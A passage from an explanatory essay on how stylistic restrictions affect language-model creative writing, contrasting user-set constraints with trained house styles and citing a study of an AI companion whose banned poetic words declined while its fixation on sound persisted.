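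The effect of a stylistic restriction depends on whether a user sets it for one piece of writing or training builds it into all of them. Someone who asks for a ghost story without adjectives is setting a known, temporary limit, much like a poet choosing a metre. The model's stock phrases no longer fit, so the story might improve, although the model studies described here didn't test this with human judges. A house style learned in training has the opposite effect because it produces the stock phrases.

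As with the names, banning particular words removes them more easily than the style behind them. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion called Lita whose developers forbade poetic language and named particular words. Relative to the amount of text, those words were 9 to 15 times rarer than in writing where the rule didn't apply. But some of the poetic style survived. Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita sent unprompted, compared with 3.5% of the participants' messages, and one participant complained of a "strong fixation on sound".

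A distributional restriction meets none of the conditions under which constraints helped people. It gives the writer nothing specific to work with, users don't know exactly what it is, and it favours answers that a good constraint would make insufficient. It can still be useful, since a model that reliably writes coherent stories is better for most purposes than one that doesn't. But the research on constraints gives no reason to think that the narrowing itself makes a model more creative. It suggests that users should give the model a specific, unfamiliar requirement, such as including a laundromat, and choose a different one for the next story.
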